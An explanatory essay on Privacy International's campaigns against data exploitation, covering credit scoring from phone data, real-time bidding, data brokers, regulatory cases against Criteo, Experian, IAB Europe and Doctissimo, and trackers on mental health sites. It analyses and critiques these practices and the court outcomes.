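# Gus Hosein and Privacy International on data exploitation and AI

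## What Hosein and Privacy International mean by data exploitation

Privacy International (PI) uses the term "data exploitation" for a set of practices in which companies and governments generate data about people, infer more from it, share it and use it for profit or power, in ways those people don't know about or can't control. PI is a London charity that has campaigned on privacy since 1990, against states as well as companies. On 19 November 2026, a British tribunal ruled that the government must acknowledge whether it secretly ordered Apple to weaken its cloud security. PI reports this win in *Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order to Apple*.

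Gus Hosein, PI's executive director, has worked on technology and human rights for more than twenty-five years, much of that time on borders and identity systems. In Plutopia's *Gus Hosein*, he recalls that PI was alone in opposing US-VISIT, the American programme that fingerprinted foreign visitors, and says the US keeps the prints for 100 years. He has also served as an outside evaluator for the UN's refugee agency. His account of data exploitation includes migrants and aid recipients, who can rarely refuse to hand over data, as well as Facebook users.

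Hosein gave the podcaster Nikola Danaylov an off-the-cuff definition of privacy in January 2021. *Gus Hosein on Privacy* (Danaylov, 2021) quotes him defining it as being able to set "the conditions by which we are seen, perceived, understood", and to choose what face one shows to others. Privacy in this sense has little to do with secrecy. People can tell the world a great deal and still have privacy if they choose what to tell and to whom, and they can lose it without telling anyone anything if a stranger's database already holds a description of them. Privacy International's *Privacy Matters* similarly defines privacy as the right to decide "who we tell what", and adds the political argument that people who control what others can know about them are better protected against arbitrary power.

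Hosein raised the same worry with aid workers in a 2018 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. *Protecting the digital beneficiary* describes a "digital person", made up of records that the real person does not control. At first, organisations use these records to check what someone tells them, as an employer might check a CV against social media. Later they stop asking. They don't need to ask a refugee about family, for example, when call logs show whom the refugee phones. Bank records show the refugee's money, and phone company records show their route. Facebook and other companies then add data on online behaviour and offer the results to aid agencies as "Data for Good", which Hosein thinks helps to launder their business model. He grants that metadata (the record of a call or payment, as opposed to its content) is hardly ever false, but he objects that people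 have no say in whether the record exists or in what others infer from it. He wants aid agencies to protect the digital person as seriously as the physical one, and in 2018 he could not name an institution that did this well.

Hosein does not think the internet had to turn out this way. In *Rewilding the Internet with Maria Farrell*, a 2025 episode of Privacy International's podcast, he recalls campaigning for online free speech in the 1990s, when "so much more was possible". Then, he says, "it all collapsed" into a single environment that a few technology companies built. Farrell, a writer on technology policy, compares that environment to a single-crop plantation, and Hosein agrees with the comparison.

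### From a phone call to a credit decision

Privacy International says in *People must know what data is generated and processed* that devices often generate more data than a service needs to work. Its 2017 hacker camp talk, *Data Exploitation*, mentions cars, pacemakers, children's toys and fridges. The owners cannot see most of this data because it is kept in storage they cannot open and travels through systems they cannot monitor. Companies and governments infer further facts from the data they hold, then use the results to sort people, predict and influence their behaviour, and make decisions about them. In *A world without data exploitation*, Privacy International complains that public debate dwells on the data people knowingly disclose, while companies and governments rely on that data less and less.

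PI's stock example is a loan applicant who phones their mother. The salary that the applicant types into a form is provided data. The phone's log of calls is observed data, since the device recorded it without anyone typing anything. Counting the calls to the mother's number produces derived data, which is data calculated from other data. If the lender predicts from the count that the applicant will repay, the prediction is inferred data. (PI files the whole example under derived data. It keeps "inferred" for more complex methods such as machine learning, which can produce a score for the risk of reoffending, or a guess at someone's race or future health.)

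The distinction affects what a person can contest. An applicant can correct a wrong salary, and the call log and the count are probably accurate. The belief that people who ring their mothers repay their loans is the most likely to be wrong, but applicants cannot correct it by pointing to their own files, because it is a claim about borrowers in general.

### Loans and delivery riders

On 4 September 2017, Privacy International (2017) published ten cases of data exploitation. They include election campaigns, connected cars, free Wi-Fi and companies that assign threat scores for the police.

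Privacy International's case on lending, *Fintech and the Financial Exploitation of Customer Data*, is closest to the phone example. Tala, a Californian start-up that lends in Kenya and elsewhere, looked at whom applicants called and when, which apps they had and where they went. Lenddo scored people on their social networks. Big Data Scoring, a British company, recorded how quickly applicants typed their answers. PI worries about mistakes. Some gay men in Kenya keep several Facebook accounts for their own safety, and PI asks how a lender that checks identity through social media will treat them. PI also worries that once any data can count as credit data, lenders have a reason to want more of all of it.

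Delivery riders have a different problem, because the company that monitors them also pays them. Privacy International's *The Gig Economy and Exploitation* reports that Deliveroo's app recorded riders' routes and how long they waited in restaurants and outside customers' doors. One rider rang to warn that his phone battery was running low and found that the company already knew. PI doubts that people can freely consent to monitoring by a company they depend on for income. The Dutch privacy regulator had reasoned the same way when it barred employers from collecting data from workers' fitness trackers. *Managed by Bots* (2022), from the digital rights network EDRi, describes PI's later work on the issue with two workers' groups, Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers and Couriers Union.

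The two case studies show that companies did these things but include no estimate of how many people lost a loan or a job as a result.

### PI's demands and the GDPR

PI wants people to be able to see their whole profile, including derived and inferred data, and to challenge important decisions about them. It wants them to be able to stop devices from generating data, with only necessary and proportionate exceptions. It also wants people to be free to use pseudonyms or stay anonymous, and manufacturers to be responsible for the security of their products for a clearly stated period.

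The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers some of this. It has applied since May 2018 and remains part of UK law in amended form. It requires an organisation to have one of six legal bases before using personal data. The best known is consent, which a person must give freely, specifically and knowingly, through a clear action, and must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Another basis, legitimate interests, allows an organisation to use data without asking for consent. The organisation must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and it cannot use this basis if the person's rights outweigh that need.

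An organisation with a legal basis for processing data still faces limits on how it uses that data. Privacy International's *A Guide for Policy Engagement on Data Protection* (2018) explains that purpose limitation requires an organisation to state at the outset why it is collecting data, and bars it from later using the data for an unrelated purpose unless it tells people and can justify the change. Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. For example, if a phone company logs calls for billing, it would have to explain how credit scoring is compatible with billing before passing the log to a lender, and the lender would need its own legal basis.

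The GDPR gives stronger protection to data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. It forbids the use of such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests alone are not enough.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute called inferences "economy class" personal data, because data protection law protected them less than any other kind of personal data while they posed perhaps the greatest risk. The EU's Court of Justice has since closed part of that gap. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on the score. According to LexisNexis' *EU GDPR*, the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would affect the law on profiling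 and automated decisions.

### How the idea differs from surveillance capitalism

Data exploitation is related to surveillance capitalism, which Shoshana Zuboff describes in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, companies record human behaviour, turn it into predictions and sell those to businesses that want to know, or steer, what people will do next. Privacy International's *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has* (June 2024) calls surveillance capitalism the dominant business model and ties it to behavioural advertising.

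PI's concept of data exploitation only partly overlaps with Zuboff's theory. Deliveroo monitors riders to run its own deliveries, and a city that fills its streets with sensors may have nothing to sell. PI counts both as data exploitation, but neither fits Zuboff's market in predictions very well. Zuboff offers a theory of why an industry behaves as it does, whereas PI describes practices and makes legal demands about them. PI's description also covers governments and employers, though it explains less than Zuboff's theory.

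### Is "exploitation" too loose a word?

It also invites the complaint that PI condemns too much at once. A bank's fraud check and a map app's traffic estimate both draw inferences that customers never see, but few people would call either one exploitation. Even PI's own cases include incidents that have little to do with data practices. The one on delivery work includes a rider who lost his contract after a restaurant reported him for collecting food with his helmet on, which may well have been unfair.

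PI's best reply is that it does have a test. Data collection is suspect when it exceeds what a service needs, and exceptions must be necessary and proportionate, standards that courts routinely apply in human rights cases. This leaves open how well the test separates harmful data collection from useful data collection.

An Indian lender provides an unusually good test using nearly the same data as PI's phone example. Until the end of 2018, the lender had access to borrowers' call records and used them as a kind of collateral, because its agents could contact the friends, relatives and colleagues of anyone who fell behind on payments. On 1 January 2019, a Google policy ended that access on Android phones. The policy didn't affect iPhones, so Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) could compare Android and iPhone applicants before and after the change in *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*.

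Applications from Android users rose by about 26%, while their chance of approval fell by 16 to 18 percentage points, roughly a quarter. Interest rates and defaults hardly changed. The lender had become choosier, and the extra refusals affected poorer, younger and first-time applicants and members of marginalised castes and tribes most. Refusals also reduced people's later access to credit. By the study's estimate, a loan from this lender raised a person's chance of later getting formal credit by 13.7 percentage points, with effects still visible after four years.

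Privacy International's *Invisible Discrimination and Poverty* argues that data exploitation harms the poorest most. It is awkward for PI that in India the poorest lost the most loans when a form of data exploitation ended. PI's lending case does ask for systems that protect poor people's rights without shutting them out, but in India these two aims conflicted.

Borrowers as a whole still gained slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that keeping call records from the lender was worth 14.3% of a month's income to a borrower. Consumer surplus, the benefit borrowers get from the market beyond what it costs them, rose by 0.53%, and the lender's profits fell by 15%.

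The direction of the 0.53% gain seems more certain than its size. The model estimates the value of privacy from the rise in applications, but some of the new applicants may mainly have been relieved that nobody would phone their boss. It also assigns the same privacy gain to every potential borrower, so a small benefit to many people outweighs a serious loss to a few. *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, gives a range of 0.23% to 0.60%, all of it positive.

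The call records were arguably necessary for lending on those terms, since the lender made fewer loans without them. If the practice fails PI's test, it fails on proportionality, because the threat of shame before family and colleagues is a severe burden to impose for a small loan. That judgement seems sound, but it depends on what the agents could do with the records and what borrowers got in return. Calling the practice "data exploitation" doesn't establish either. The term is useful for drawing attention to data practices that people cannot see, but the harm must be shown separately in each case.

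### Other people's data

The borrowers' friends had not agreed to anything. Their numbers were stored in the borrowers' phones, so even full control over their own data would not have stopped the lender's agents from calling them.

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has developed a general theory of this kind of problem. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* argues that technology companies mainly want insights about populations and care much less about facts specific to one person. A lender that studies thousands of borrowers' call logs learns something about everyone who resembles those borrowers. It can apply what it learns to a new applicant whose logs it never studied, and one borrower withholding a log barely changes the result. Some reformers want to give individuals control over their data, and others want individuals to be paid for it. *Socializing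 Data Value* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that both groups "miss the point of data production", which is to put people into relations with one another as members of populations. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which of those relations are worth having.

PI is vulnerable to this criticism because five of the nine demands in its core statement begin with the word "individuals" or "people". But PI also asks for things that no individual could obtain alone. In *We should know all our data and profiles*, it calls for protections against group profiling, which often falls outside data protection law. It also wants regulators to limit how much data companies generate, whether or not anyone complains. In September 2026, PI argued in *Interoperability, Privacy, and the Limits of the Digital Markets Act* that weak competition lets platforms get away with tracking, a problem that better consent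 forms would not address. Even on Viljoen's view, individual rights keep some value, because a person who can demand their own profile may be the first outsider to learn what a company infers about everybody.

The Indian case supports Viljoen on the main point. Before 2019, a borrower could keep call records private only by going without the loan. A single rule for every Android phone then protected borrowers and their friends together. But the rule was hardly democratic, because Google made it and neither the borrowers who gained privacy nor the applicants who lost credit had a vote.

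## How advertising technology and data brokers collect and trade personal data

The Indian borrowers at least knew which company could read their call records, but someone who opens a news article online usually doesn't know how many companies learn of the visit. Most of those companies have nothing to do with the news.

### One page visit

When someone reads an article on a site that sells advertising space, their browser fetches the text from the publisher. The page also contains third-party trackers, which are bits of code, cookies or images that make the browser send data about the visit to other companies. Each company receives the address of the page and the reader's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It also reads an identifier from a cookie, a small file it stored in the browser on an earlier visit, or stores a new one if there is none. The identifier is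 usually a random string that doesn't include the reader's name, but a company with trackers on thousands of sites sees the same string on all of them and can join the visits into one history. In phone apps, companies can do this with an advertising ID supplied by the operating system.

The advertising slot is then sold through real-time bidding (RTB), an automatic auction that takes milliseconds, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. In *What is Real Time Bidding?*, Geoghegan (2025) explains that a supply-side platform works for the publisher, demand-side platforms work for advertisers, and an exchange runs the auction between them, though large companies often play more than one of these roles.

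The exchange puts what it can find out about the reader into a "bid request" and broadcasts it to possible buyers. According to IAPP's *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, a bid request can include:

- the reader's IP address, type of device and advertising ID
- the reader's location, to within a few metres
- browsing behaviour
- inferences about political interests, health or sexual orientation

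The demand-side platforms estimate what this reader is worth to their clients and bid. The page then shows an advertisement from the winning platform's client. The losing platforms received the same request and may still have it after the auction.

Sources disagree about how many companies receive this data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says dozens and sometimes hundreds for each auction, while EFF says thousands. The figures may differ partly because some count all the companies that can receive such data and others count only those that receive a particular request. In 2022, Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive real-time bidding (RTB) data about people in the US, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022).

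ICCL also made the best-known estimate of how often these broadcasts happen. *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) puts the daily average at 747 for an American and 376 for a European, with 462 in the UK and 149 in Romania. These figures count broadcasts, which do not always lead to an advertisement. They come from a confidential industry source, so outsiders cannot check them, and ICCL regards them as low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. The American average also looks low against ICCL's own US total of 294 billion broadcasts a day, which is nearly 900 per resident. Several hundred a day seems a safe estimate, at least for 2022. Geoghegan was still using ICCL's yearly total of 178 trillion broadcasts in 2025.

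In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker in the American state of Georgia, had kept data from bid requests in advertising auctions whether or not it won them. The exchanges' rules prohibited any use of the data outside advertising, but FTC staff pointed out that experts had already warned that few, if any, technical controls stop bidders from keeping it. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that, according to the complaint, 60% of the broker's location data between 2018 and June 2020 came from these auctions. Mobilewalla also allegedly drew a virtual boundary around certain health centres and the homes of employees to help a client poach nurses for a competitor.

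Mobilewalla settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC's final order bans it from collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions. The case was the first in which the agency alleged that this practice was unfair. The order binds only Mobilewalla, and other bidders still receive the same bid requests.

### How a broker builds and sells a profile

Data brokers were in business long before online ad auctions. The best public description of a broker's methods concerns Experian, a credit reference agency whose British marketing arm sells data for offline advertising, such as letters and leaflets. A long dispute with the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made those methods public, and the Upper Tribunal's *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024) describes them in detail.

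Experian collects data from public records, other businesses and its own credit reference business. The open electoral register provides names and addresses, and other public records provide company directorships and county court judgments. The other businesses include a gardeners' club and suppliers that run 148 websites where people give their contact details in return for discounts, price comparisons or surveys. The credit reference business supplies names, addresses and dates of birth.

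The credit data helps Experian match records from different sources to the same person. The resulting database covers about 51 million people, effectively every adult in the UK. A profile holds up to 13 facts, up to 49 derived data points and up to 370 "modelled" ones. The modelled data points are predictions, which PI would call inferred data.

Experian then sorts the population into segments, or groups of people or households with similar traits. Its Mosaic product has 15 broad groups, 66 household types and 155 person types, and Experian adds their codes to individual profiles.

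Experian sells the results in two main ways. A client can send in a list of its own customers and have Experian add traits to each name. A client that wants new customers can buy the names and addresses of people who, for example, are a certain age or are more likely than average to welcome direct mail. Experian does not give out the names and addresses of the roughly 25 million people whose details it has only from credit files, but it will add traits to their names if the client already has them. Clients receive four attributes on average, a small part of a profile that runs to many pages.

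Experian told the tribunal that it does not track anyone's internet activity. Other brokers combine the two trades. According to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Mobilewalla collected data from auctions and also bought location data and phone numbers from other brokers. A company that holds both a phone's movements and its number is much closer to identifying the person behind a random identifier.

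The biggest brokers work on a larger scale than Experian's British arm. Privacy International told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that the American broker Acxiom claimed to have data on about 700 million consumers, with over 5,000 data elements in its products.

### Cambridge Analytica and the industry around it

Few people had heard of this industry in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people. The data came from an academic's personality quiz app, which collected information about the people who took the quiz and about their Facebook friends, who had not consented.

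Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook are part of an industrial sector*, published that month, describes the scandal as three stories: political parties had exploited data again, Facebook had broken its users' trust again, and an industry of data brokers was working out of sight. PI calls the third story the "most fundamental". Its main example is Equifax, a credit agency that had lost more than 148 million records in a breach the year before. Many of the victims had little idea that Equifax held any data on them.

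Cambridge Analytica had boasted that it could infer voters' personalities and match messages to them. The ICO seized the firm's servers and reported to Parliament in October 2020, and its findings cast doubt on that claim. The firm mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the staff also worried about the gap between what the firm told clients and what it was really doing.

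The ICO found that the firm had bought large amounts of commercial data about American voters and combined it with the Facebook material, which supports PI's claim about how the broker trade worked. The claim fits the scandal less well, because the data that made the headlines was obtained through Facebook's own rules for apps, not from a broker.

PI also wrote that parties and governments build profiles to "shape our behaviour, and manipulate us". That is a fair description of what they want, but the ICO's findings give little reason to think that Cambridge Analytica could do it. Anyone who cites the firm as proof that psychological targeting swings elections is relying on its sales pitch. PI's basic objection doesn't depend on whether the targeting worked, because the quiz-takers' friends lost control of their data either way.

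### Seven complaints

Privacy International had promised to pursue the brokers, and on 8 November 2018 it filed complaints against seven companies with the French, Irish and British regulators. The complaints named two data brokers (Acxiom and Oracle), three ad-tech companies (Criteo, Quantcast and Tapad) and two credit agencies (Equifax and Experian). Its evidence came from more than 50 requests for personal data under the GDPR, and from the companies' marketing material and privacy policies.

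PI mainly alleged that the seven companies had no legal basis for profiling people. It said that when they relied on consent, they could not show that anyone had given it freely and knowingly, and that when they relied on legitimate interests, they had not properly weighed the effect on people's rights. PI also accused them of breaking the GDPR's rules on transparency, fairness, accuracy, purpose limitation and data minimisation, and of using sensitive data without a valid ground.

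Fortune (2018) collected the companies' replies to the complaint. Criteo objected that it had answered a PI questionnaire in May and heard nothing more until it learnt of the complaint. Criteo and Experian both said they complied with the GDPR, while Oracle, Quantcast and Equifax declined to comment.

Criteo and Experian both went on to fight their regulators through the courts. Criteo lost, and Experian mostly won.

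Criteo shows people advertisements across the web for things they have looked at. In June 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined it €40 million after complaints from PI and from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Criteo appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and lost on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026) sets out the findings. Criteo relied on its partner websites to obtain consent and could not prove that visitors had given it. When people asked Criteo to erase their data, it stopped showing them personalised advertisements but kept the data and went on using it to improve its algorithms. It had not told users that it used their data to improve its algorithms.

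Criteo argued that its identifiers were not personal data because it had no key that linked them to names. The court disagreed, because Criteo held so much information alongside each identifier that it could have identified at least some people without disproportionate effort. Peter Craddock, a data lawyer, objects that "at least some" is a weak basis for a fine that the court justified by the scale of the whole operation, which involved over 370 million identifiers in the EU. That seems a fair point about the size of the fine, but it doesn't help Criteo's case on consent or erasure. The ruling is narrower than PI's original allegation, because it leaves Criteo free to track people whose valid consent it can prove.

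The ICO was already investigating Experian when PI complained, so PI was not solely responsible for the case. In October 2020, the ICO ordered Experian to write to everyone whose data it had obtained from other sources, or stop using the data. Experian appealed, and in February 2023 the First-tier Tribunal sided with it on most points. The tribunal thought that people could learn enough by following links from their bank's privacy notice to Experian's website. It also held that modelled data was less intrusive than real data because it might be wrong, and that the worst likely outcome for anyone was receiving a marketing leaflet.

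The tribunal ruled against Experian on some points. It found that Experian had broken the law by sending no privacy notice to about 5.3 million people whose details it took from public registers, and ordered it to set up a system for notifying people whose data came from those registers. It also found that Experian had previously broken the law by taking data that other companies had collected by consent and using it on the basis of legitimate interests, a practice Experian had since stopped.

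The ICO appealed and lost again in April 2024. The Upper Tribunal's *Information Commissioner v Experian Press Summary* (2024) calls the first decision "neither well-structured nor particularly well-reasoned". But the judges could overturn it only for an error of law, and they found none. The ICO (2024) expressed regret and chose not to appeal further.

The ruling is a real setback for PI, but a weaker endorsement of Experian than it seems. The ICO's main witness admitted under questioning that part of his statement was "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse", and on appeal the ICO did not contest the finding that nobody was likely to have suffered damage or distress. A better-prepared case might have gone differently. The tribunal's confidence in hyperlinks is also hard to reconcile with its own figures. Since April 2018, visitors from only 130,000 unique IP addresses had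 opened Experian's explanatory pages, while the database covered 51 million people. The tribunal attributed this to choice, reasoning that most people do not care what happens to their data. But it also said that guessing how many people knew the marketing business existed would be speculative, and people cannot choose to ignore a business they don't know about.

The burden of proof explains much of the contrast between the two cases. A company that relies on consent has to prove it, so Criteo lost for lack of evidence. Experian relied on legitimate interests, and in its case the lack of evidence counted against the regulator.

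### The consent pop-up in court

Criteo's trouble with proving consent affects the whole ad-tech industry. The industry's common system for recording consent is the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), which belongs to the trade association IAB Europe. European websites often use it for the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. The framework turns each visitor's choices into a string of characters, the TC String, and passes it to the companies involved in the auction.

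In February 2022 the Belgian regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework. The EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that a TC String can be personal data. On 14 May 2025, the Market Court in Brussels annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the breaches and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The Market Court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the TC Strings, but not for what happens to data in the auctions.

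Both sides claimed victory. Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) says the court found the industry's consent model illegal. Mondaq points out that the word "illegal" does not appear in the judgment, which found that the framework as implemented fell short of the GDPR. The judgment concerned version 2.0 of the framework, which the industry had already replaced. Under version 2.2, companies can no longer rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising and must ask for consent.

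IAB Europe won in the Market Court on 7 January 2026. The court annulled the regulator's 2023 approval of a plan for fixing the framework because the plan assumed that IAB Europe was responsible for more than it is. IAB Europe (2026) called the ruling "an opportunity for a reset". The regulator has to decide again, and PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* reports that the regulator has made ad tech an enforcement priority for 2026 to 2028.

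After four years of litigation, the Belgian courts have settled who is responsible for the record of a visitor's consent, but not who is responsible for the copies of a bid request that go to the losing bidders. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also change the law so that whether data counts as personal depends more on which company holds it. noyb fears that tracking companies would use this change to escape the GDPR. They might try to do so with an argument like Criteo's about identifiers.

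### Does tracking pay for free services?

The industry's main defence is economic. Advertising pays for free news, search and social media, and advertisers pay more when they know who is seeing their ads. Experian made a similar argument in court, saying that efficient marketing leads to lower prices. ICCL estimates that the RTB industry's revenue in the US and Europe was more than $117 billion in 2021.

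Estimates of how much publishers' advertising revenue depends on tracking vary widely. In a 2019 experiment, Google switched off third-party cookies for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers, and the publishers' average revenue from those visitors fell by 52%. The same year, the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of advertising sales by one large American media company. After allowing for other differences between visitors, they found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue from an advertisement by about 4%.

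Google has an obvious interest in the larger number, but its experiment was randomised, unlike the other study. The smaller number comes from a single company and depends on how well the statistics made tracked and untracked visitors comparable. Both studies are also limited because advertisers who wanted tracked readers could still pay to reach them elsewhere. If tracking ended for everyone, advertisers would have to spend the money on untracked readers or not at all. Publishers might then lose much less than 52%, though neither study can be used to estimate how much less.

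Privacy International (PI) mostly answers that users have little choice. In its 2019 evidence, it argued that people cannot opt out of data exploitation, because a few companies hold so much power that no equivalent service exists. It also cited an estimate that an average internet user would need 76 working days a year to read every privacy policy they came across. These points are a good reply to the claim that users have knowingly traded their data for free services, but they don't address the problem of a newspaper that would lose half its advertising income. PI would have a stronger case if it said what should replace that money.

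The economic defence covers only the data that helps to sell the advertisement. Losing bidders in an advertising auction also receive data about the reader, but they pay the publisher nothing. Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it had lost and used it to help a client poach nurses, and none of the money it earned from this paid for the article the reader had opened.

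## What mental health websites sent to third parties

Trackers collect data about what people read online. On a page about depression, this data may reveal a visitor's condition, sometimes through the page's address alone. In September 2019, PI published *Your Mental Health for Sale*, a study of who receives this data when people in France, Germany and the UK look for help online.

### How PI scanned the pages

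Privacy International picked 136 popular web pages about depression and examined them with webxray, an open-source tool. Webxray opens each page in a browser and logs requests to domains other than the site's own, along with the cookies that come back. It then looks up which company owns each domain and what the company uses it for, such as marketing. The cookies in Privacy International's results arrived before a visitor could accept or refuse them.

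PI found that 97.78% of the pages had a third-party element, which could be a font or visual effect as well as a tracker. More importantly, 76.04% had third-party trackers for marketing. DoubleClick, Google's advertising service, was on 70.39% of the pages, and Facebook's trackers were the most common after Google's.

French pages placed 44.49 cookies on average, nearly six times the German average of 7.82, though a few extreme pages can inflate an average. The UK average was 12.24. In Germany, 61.36% of pages contacted third parties for marketing, a lower share than in the whole sample.

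The percentages don't quite fit 136 pages. 133 out of 136 would be 97.79%, while 132 out of 135 rounds to 97.78%, so one page is probably missing from the count. The marketing figure fits neither total, since 103 out of 135 would be 76.30%. PI may have averaged the three countries' percentages. These differences hardly change the result, and "about three quarters" is a safe description of the marketing figure.

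Because PI chose popular pages, its results better represent what someone looking for help was likely to open than mental health sites in general. Some press reports referred to more than 100 "websites", but PI had counted pages, and one site can have many.

### What happened to the answers

PI looked more closely at nine depression tests, the first three Google results for "depression test" in each country. Four of the nine sent answers or a score to at least one third party.

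Depression.org.nz, a New Zealand public health site that evidently ranked well in Britain too, had a test with nine questions. Visitors answered each one on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The site wrote all nine answers and the total score into the address of the results page. In PI's example, the answers were 3, 0, 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2 and 3, for a score of 18.

To display that page, the browser had to request scripts, images and videos from other companies' servers. At the time, such requests normally included the page's full address, so each company received the answers it contained. Privacy International's *Taking a depression test online?* lists Facebook, YouTube, DoubleClick and Hotjar among the recipients. Hotjar sells software that can record what visitors do on a page.

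Nine questions on this scale match the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression. If the site kept the usual order, the last answer, a 3, would mean the visitor had thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day.

The site may well not have meant to send any of this, and PI acknowledges that websites sometimes share more than they realise. Browsers have since started sending less of this data. Since 2020, Chrome has by default sent other companies only the site's domain, but a tracker's own script can still read the full address and send it.

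PasseportSanté, a French-language site, also put answers in the address, and its test contacted 41 third-party services. Doctissimo, one of France's biggest health sites, used a test form supplied by a company called Qualifio. The visitor's browser sent Qualifio each answer with a unique identifier from a cookie. Qualifio knew the questions, so it could tell what each answer meant. The connection was unencrypted, so someone else on the network could have read the answers too.

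The fourth site belonged to Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It sent Adobe the name of its mood test and the visitor's final score, apparently to measure how people used the site. The NHS told PI that nobody could identify a visitor from this data and that it shared no data with third parties. It presumably regarded Adobe as a supplier working on its behalf. That distinction is reasonable and makes the NHS case less serious than sending the answers to Facebook, but the score still went to another company.

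### Contact is not the same as sale

The BBC's *Mental-health information 'sold to advertisers'* and Futurism's *Mental Health Sites Sell Your Psychological Data to Advertisers* both presented the study as evidence of a trade in health data. PI's own title also included the words "for Sale", but the study's methods could not detect a sale.

Webxray shows that a page contacted another company, which usually learns the page's address. On a test page, that address almost always contained the words "depression" and "test". Checking whether the answers were also sent requires taking the test and reading the outgoing traffic, as PI did for the nine tests. Neither method can reveal payments, because companies arrange those by contract, outside the visitor's browser.

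Real-time bidding comes closest to a sale. Doctissimo, PasseportSanté and the German site Netdoktor appeared to use it. In a bid request, Doctissimo sent the page's address and keywords such as "dépression" and "déprimé" (depressed) to a server hosted by Google. Such data helps buyers decide what to pay for the ad slot, so one could fairly call this selling data about an interest in depression. PI did not show that anyone auctioned the test answers, and it could not see which bidders received the keywords.

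*What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, reports that in 2023 a researcher named Kim identified 11 brokers that would sell information about the mental health of Americans, covering conditions such as depression and bipolar disorder. Large orders cost as little as $0.06 per record. This shows that a market for such data exists, but it doesn't connect that market to the websites PI tested.

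PI's study also does not establish what the recipients did with the data. Zeng and colleagues looked for one likely effect and found that people saw 2.3 more health advertisements for every 100 health pages they browsed. The effect is small, but someone who has just taken a depression test might mind even one such advertisement.

### Some sites changed, for a while

Doctissimo rejected PI's account. Lovell's *Privacy International report claims European websites sell mental health information to advertisers* quotes the site's spokesperson, Olivier Abecassis, as saying that test answers were "fully anonymous". Abecassis also said that the site did not use real-time bidding for medical data. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the traffic PI recorded, which included a unique identifier attached to the answers and depression keywords in a bid request.

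Other sites responded better. When PI scanned the pages again in late November 2019, the NHS test no longer contacted any third party. The mental health charity Mind said it had removed its marketing trackers until it finished a review. The New Zealand site dropped Hotjar and several other services but left the answers in the web address, so Facebook, Google, Amazon and YouTube still received them.

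Privacy International (2020) published the second scan on 31 January. The share of German pages that contacted third parties for marketing had fallen from 61.36% (27 out of 44) to 50% (22 out of 44).

Privacy International's *Mental health websites don't have to sell your data. Most still do* also reports that 42 of 132 pages had reduced the number of third parties they contacted, and credits this to PI's research and advocacy. The NHS and Mind probably acted because of PI. The claim is weaker for the other pages, since sites often add and remove advertising trackers and PI had no comparison group of unrelated pages. Despite these reductions, the number of third-party elements rose in all three countries. A page about depression treatments on the French site Eurekasanté went from 36 third parties to 71.

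Mind's improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. In 2023, the Observer found Meta Pixel, Facebook's tracking tool, on the websites of Mind and three other British charities. The Guardian's *Mental health websites sent vulnerable users’ sensitive data to Facebook* reports that the tool sent Facebook details of clicks and page views, matched to IP addresses and often to Facebook account IDs. Most of the charities then removed the tool.

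### What the French regulator decided

On 26 June 2020, Privacy International (PI) complained to the CNIL about Doctissimo. PI's *Mental health site sharing your personal data?* (2020) describes a consent banner that vanished as soon as a visitor scrolled or clicked a link. The site counted this as consent to share data with 556 partners. Doctissimo replaced the banner two days after the complaint, and by January 2021 visitors could refuse tracking and had to tick a consent box before each test. But they could not take a test without agreeing to share their data with Qualifio, which Doctissimo still did not name. Later that year the site began offering visitors a choice between tracking cookies and a paid subscription.

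The CNIL fined Doctissimo €380,000 in May 2023, of which €280,000 was for breaching the GDPR and €100,000 was for breaking French rules on cookies. The CNIL held that answers to the health tests were health data, which Doctissimo had needed explicit consent to collect. The company said only about 5% of its tests collected such data.

The decision also refutes the claim that the answers were "fully anonymous". Until October 2020, Doctissimo kept answers and IP addresses for 24 months, according to the *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2024) from the EDPB, the board that coordinates EU data protection regulators. It then cut this to three months and tried to anonymise the data by running it through a standard scrambling function without a secret key. That doesn't work well, because anyone can run every likely value through the same function and see which result matches.

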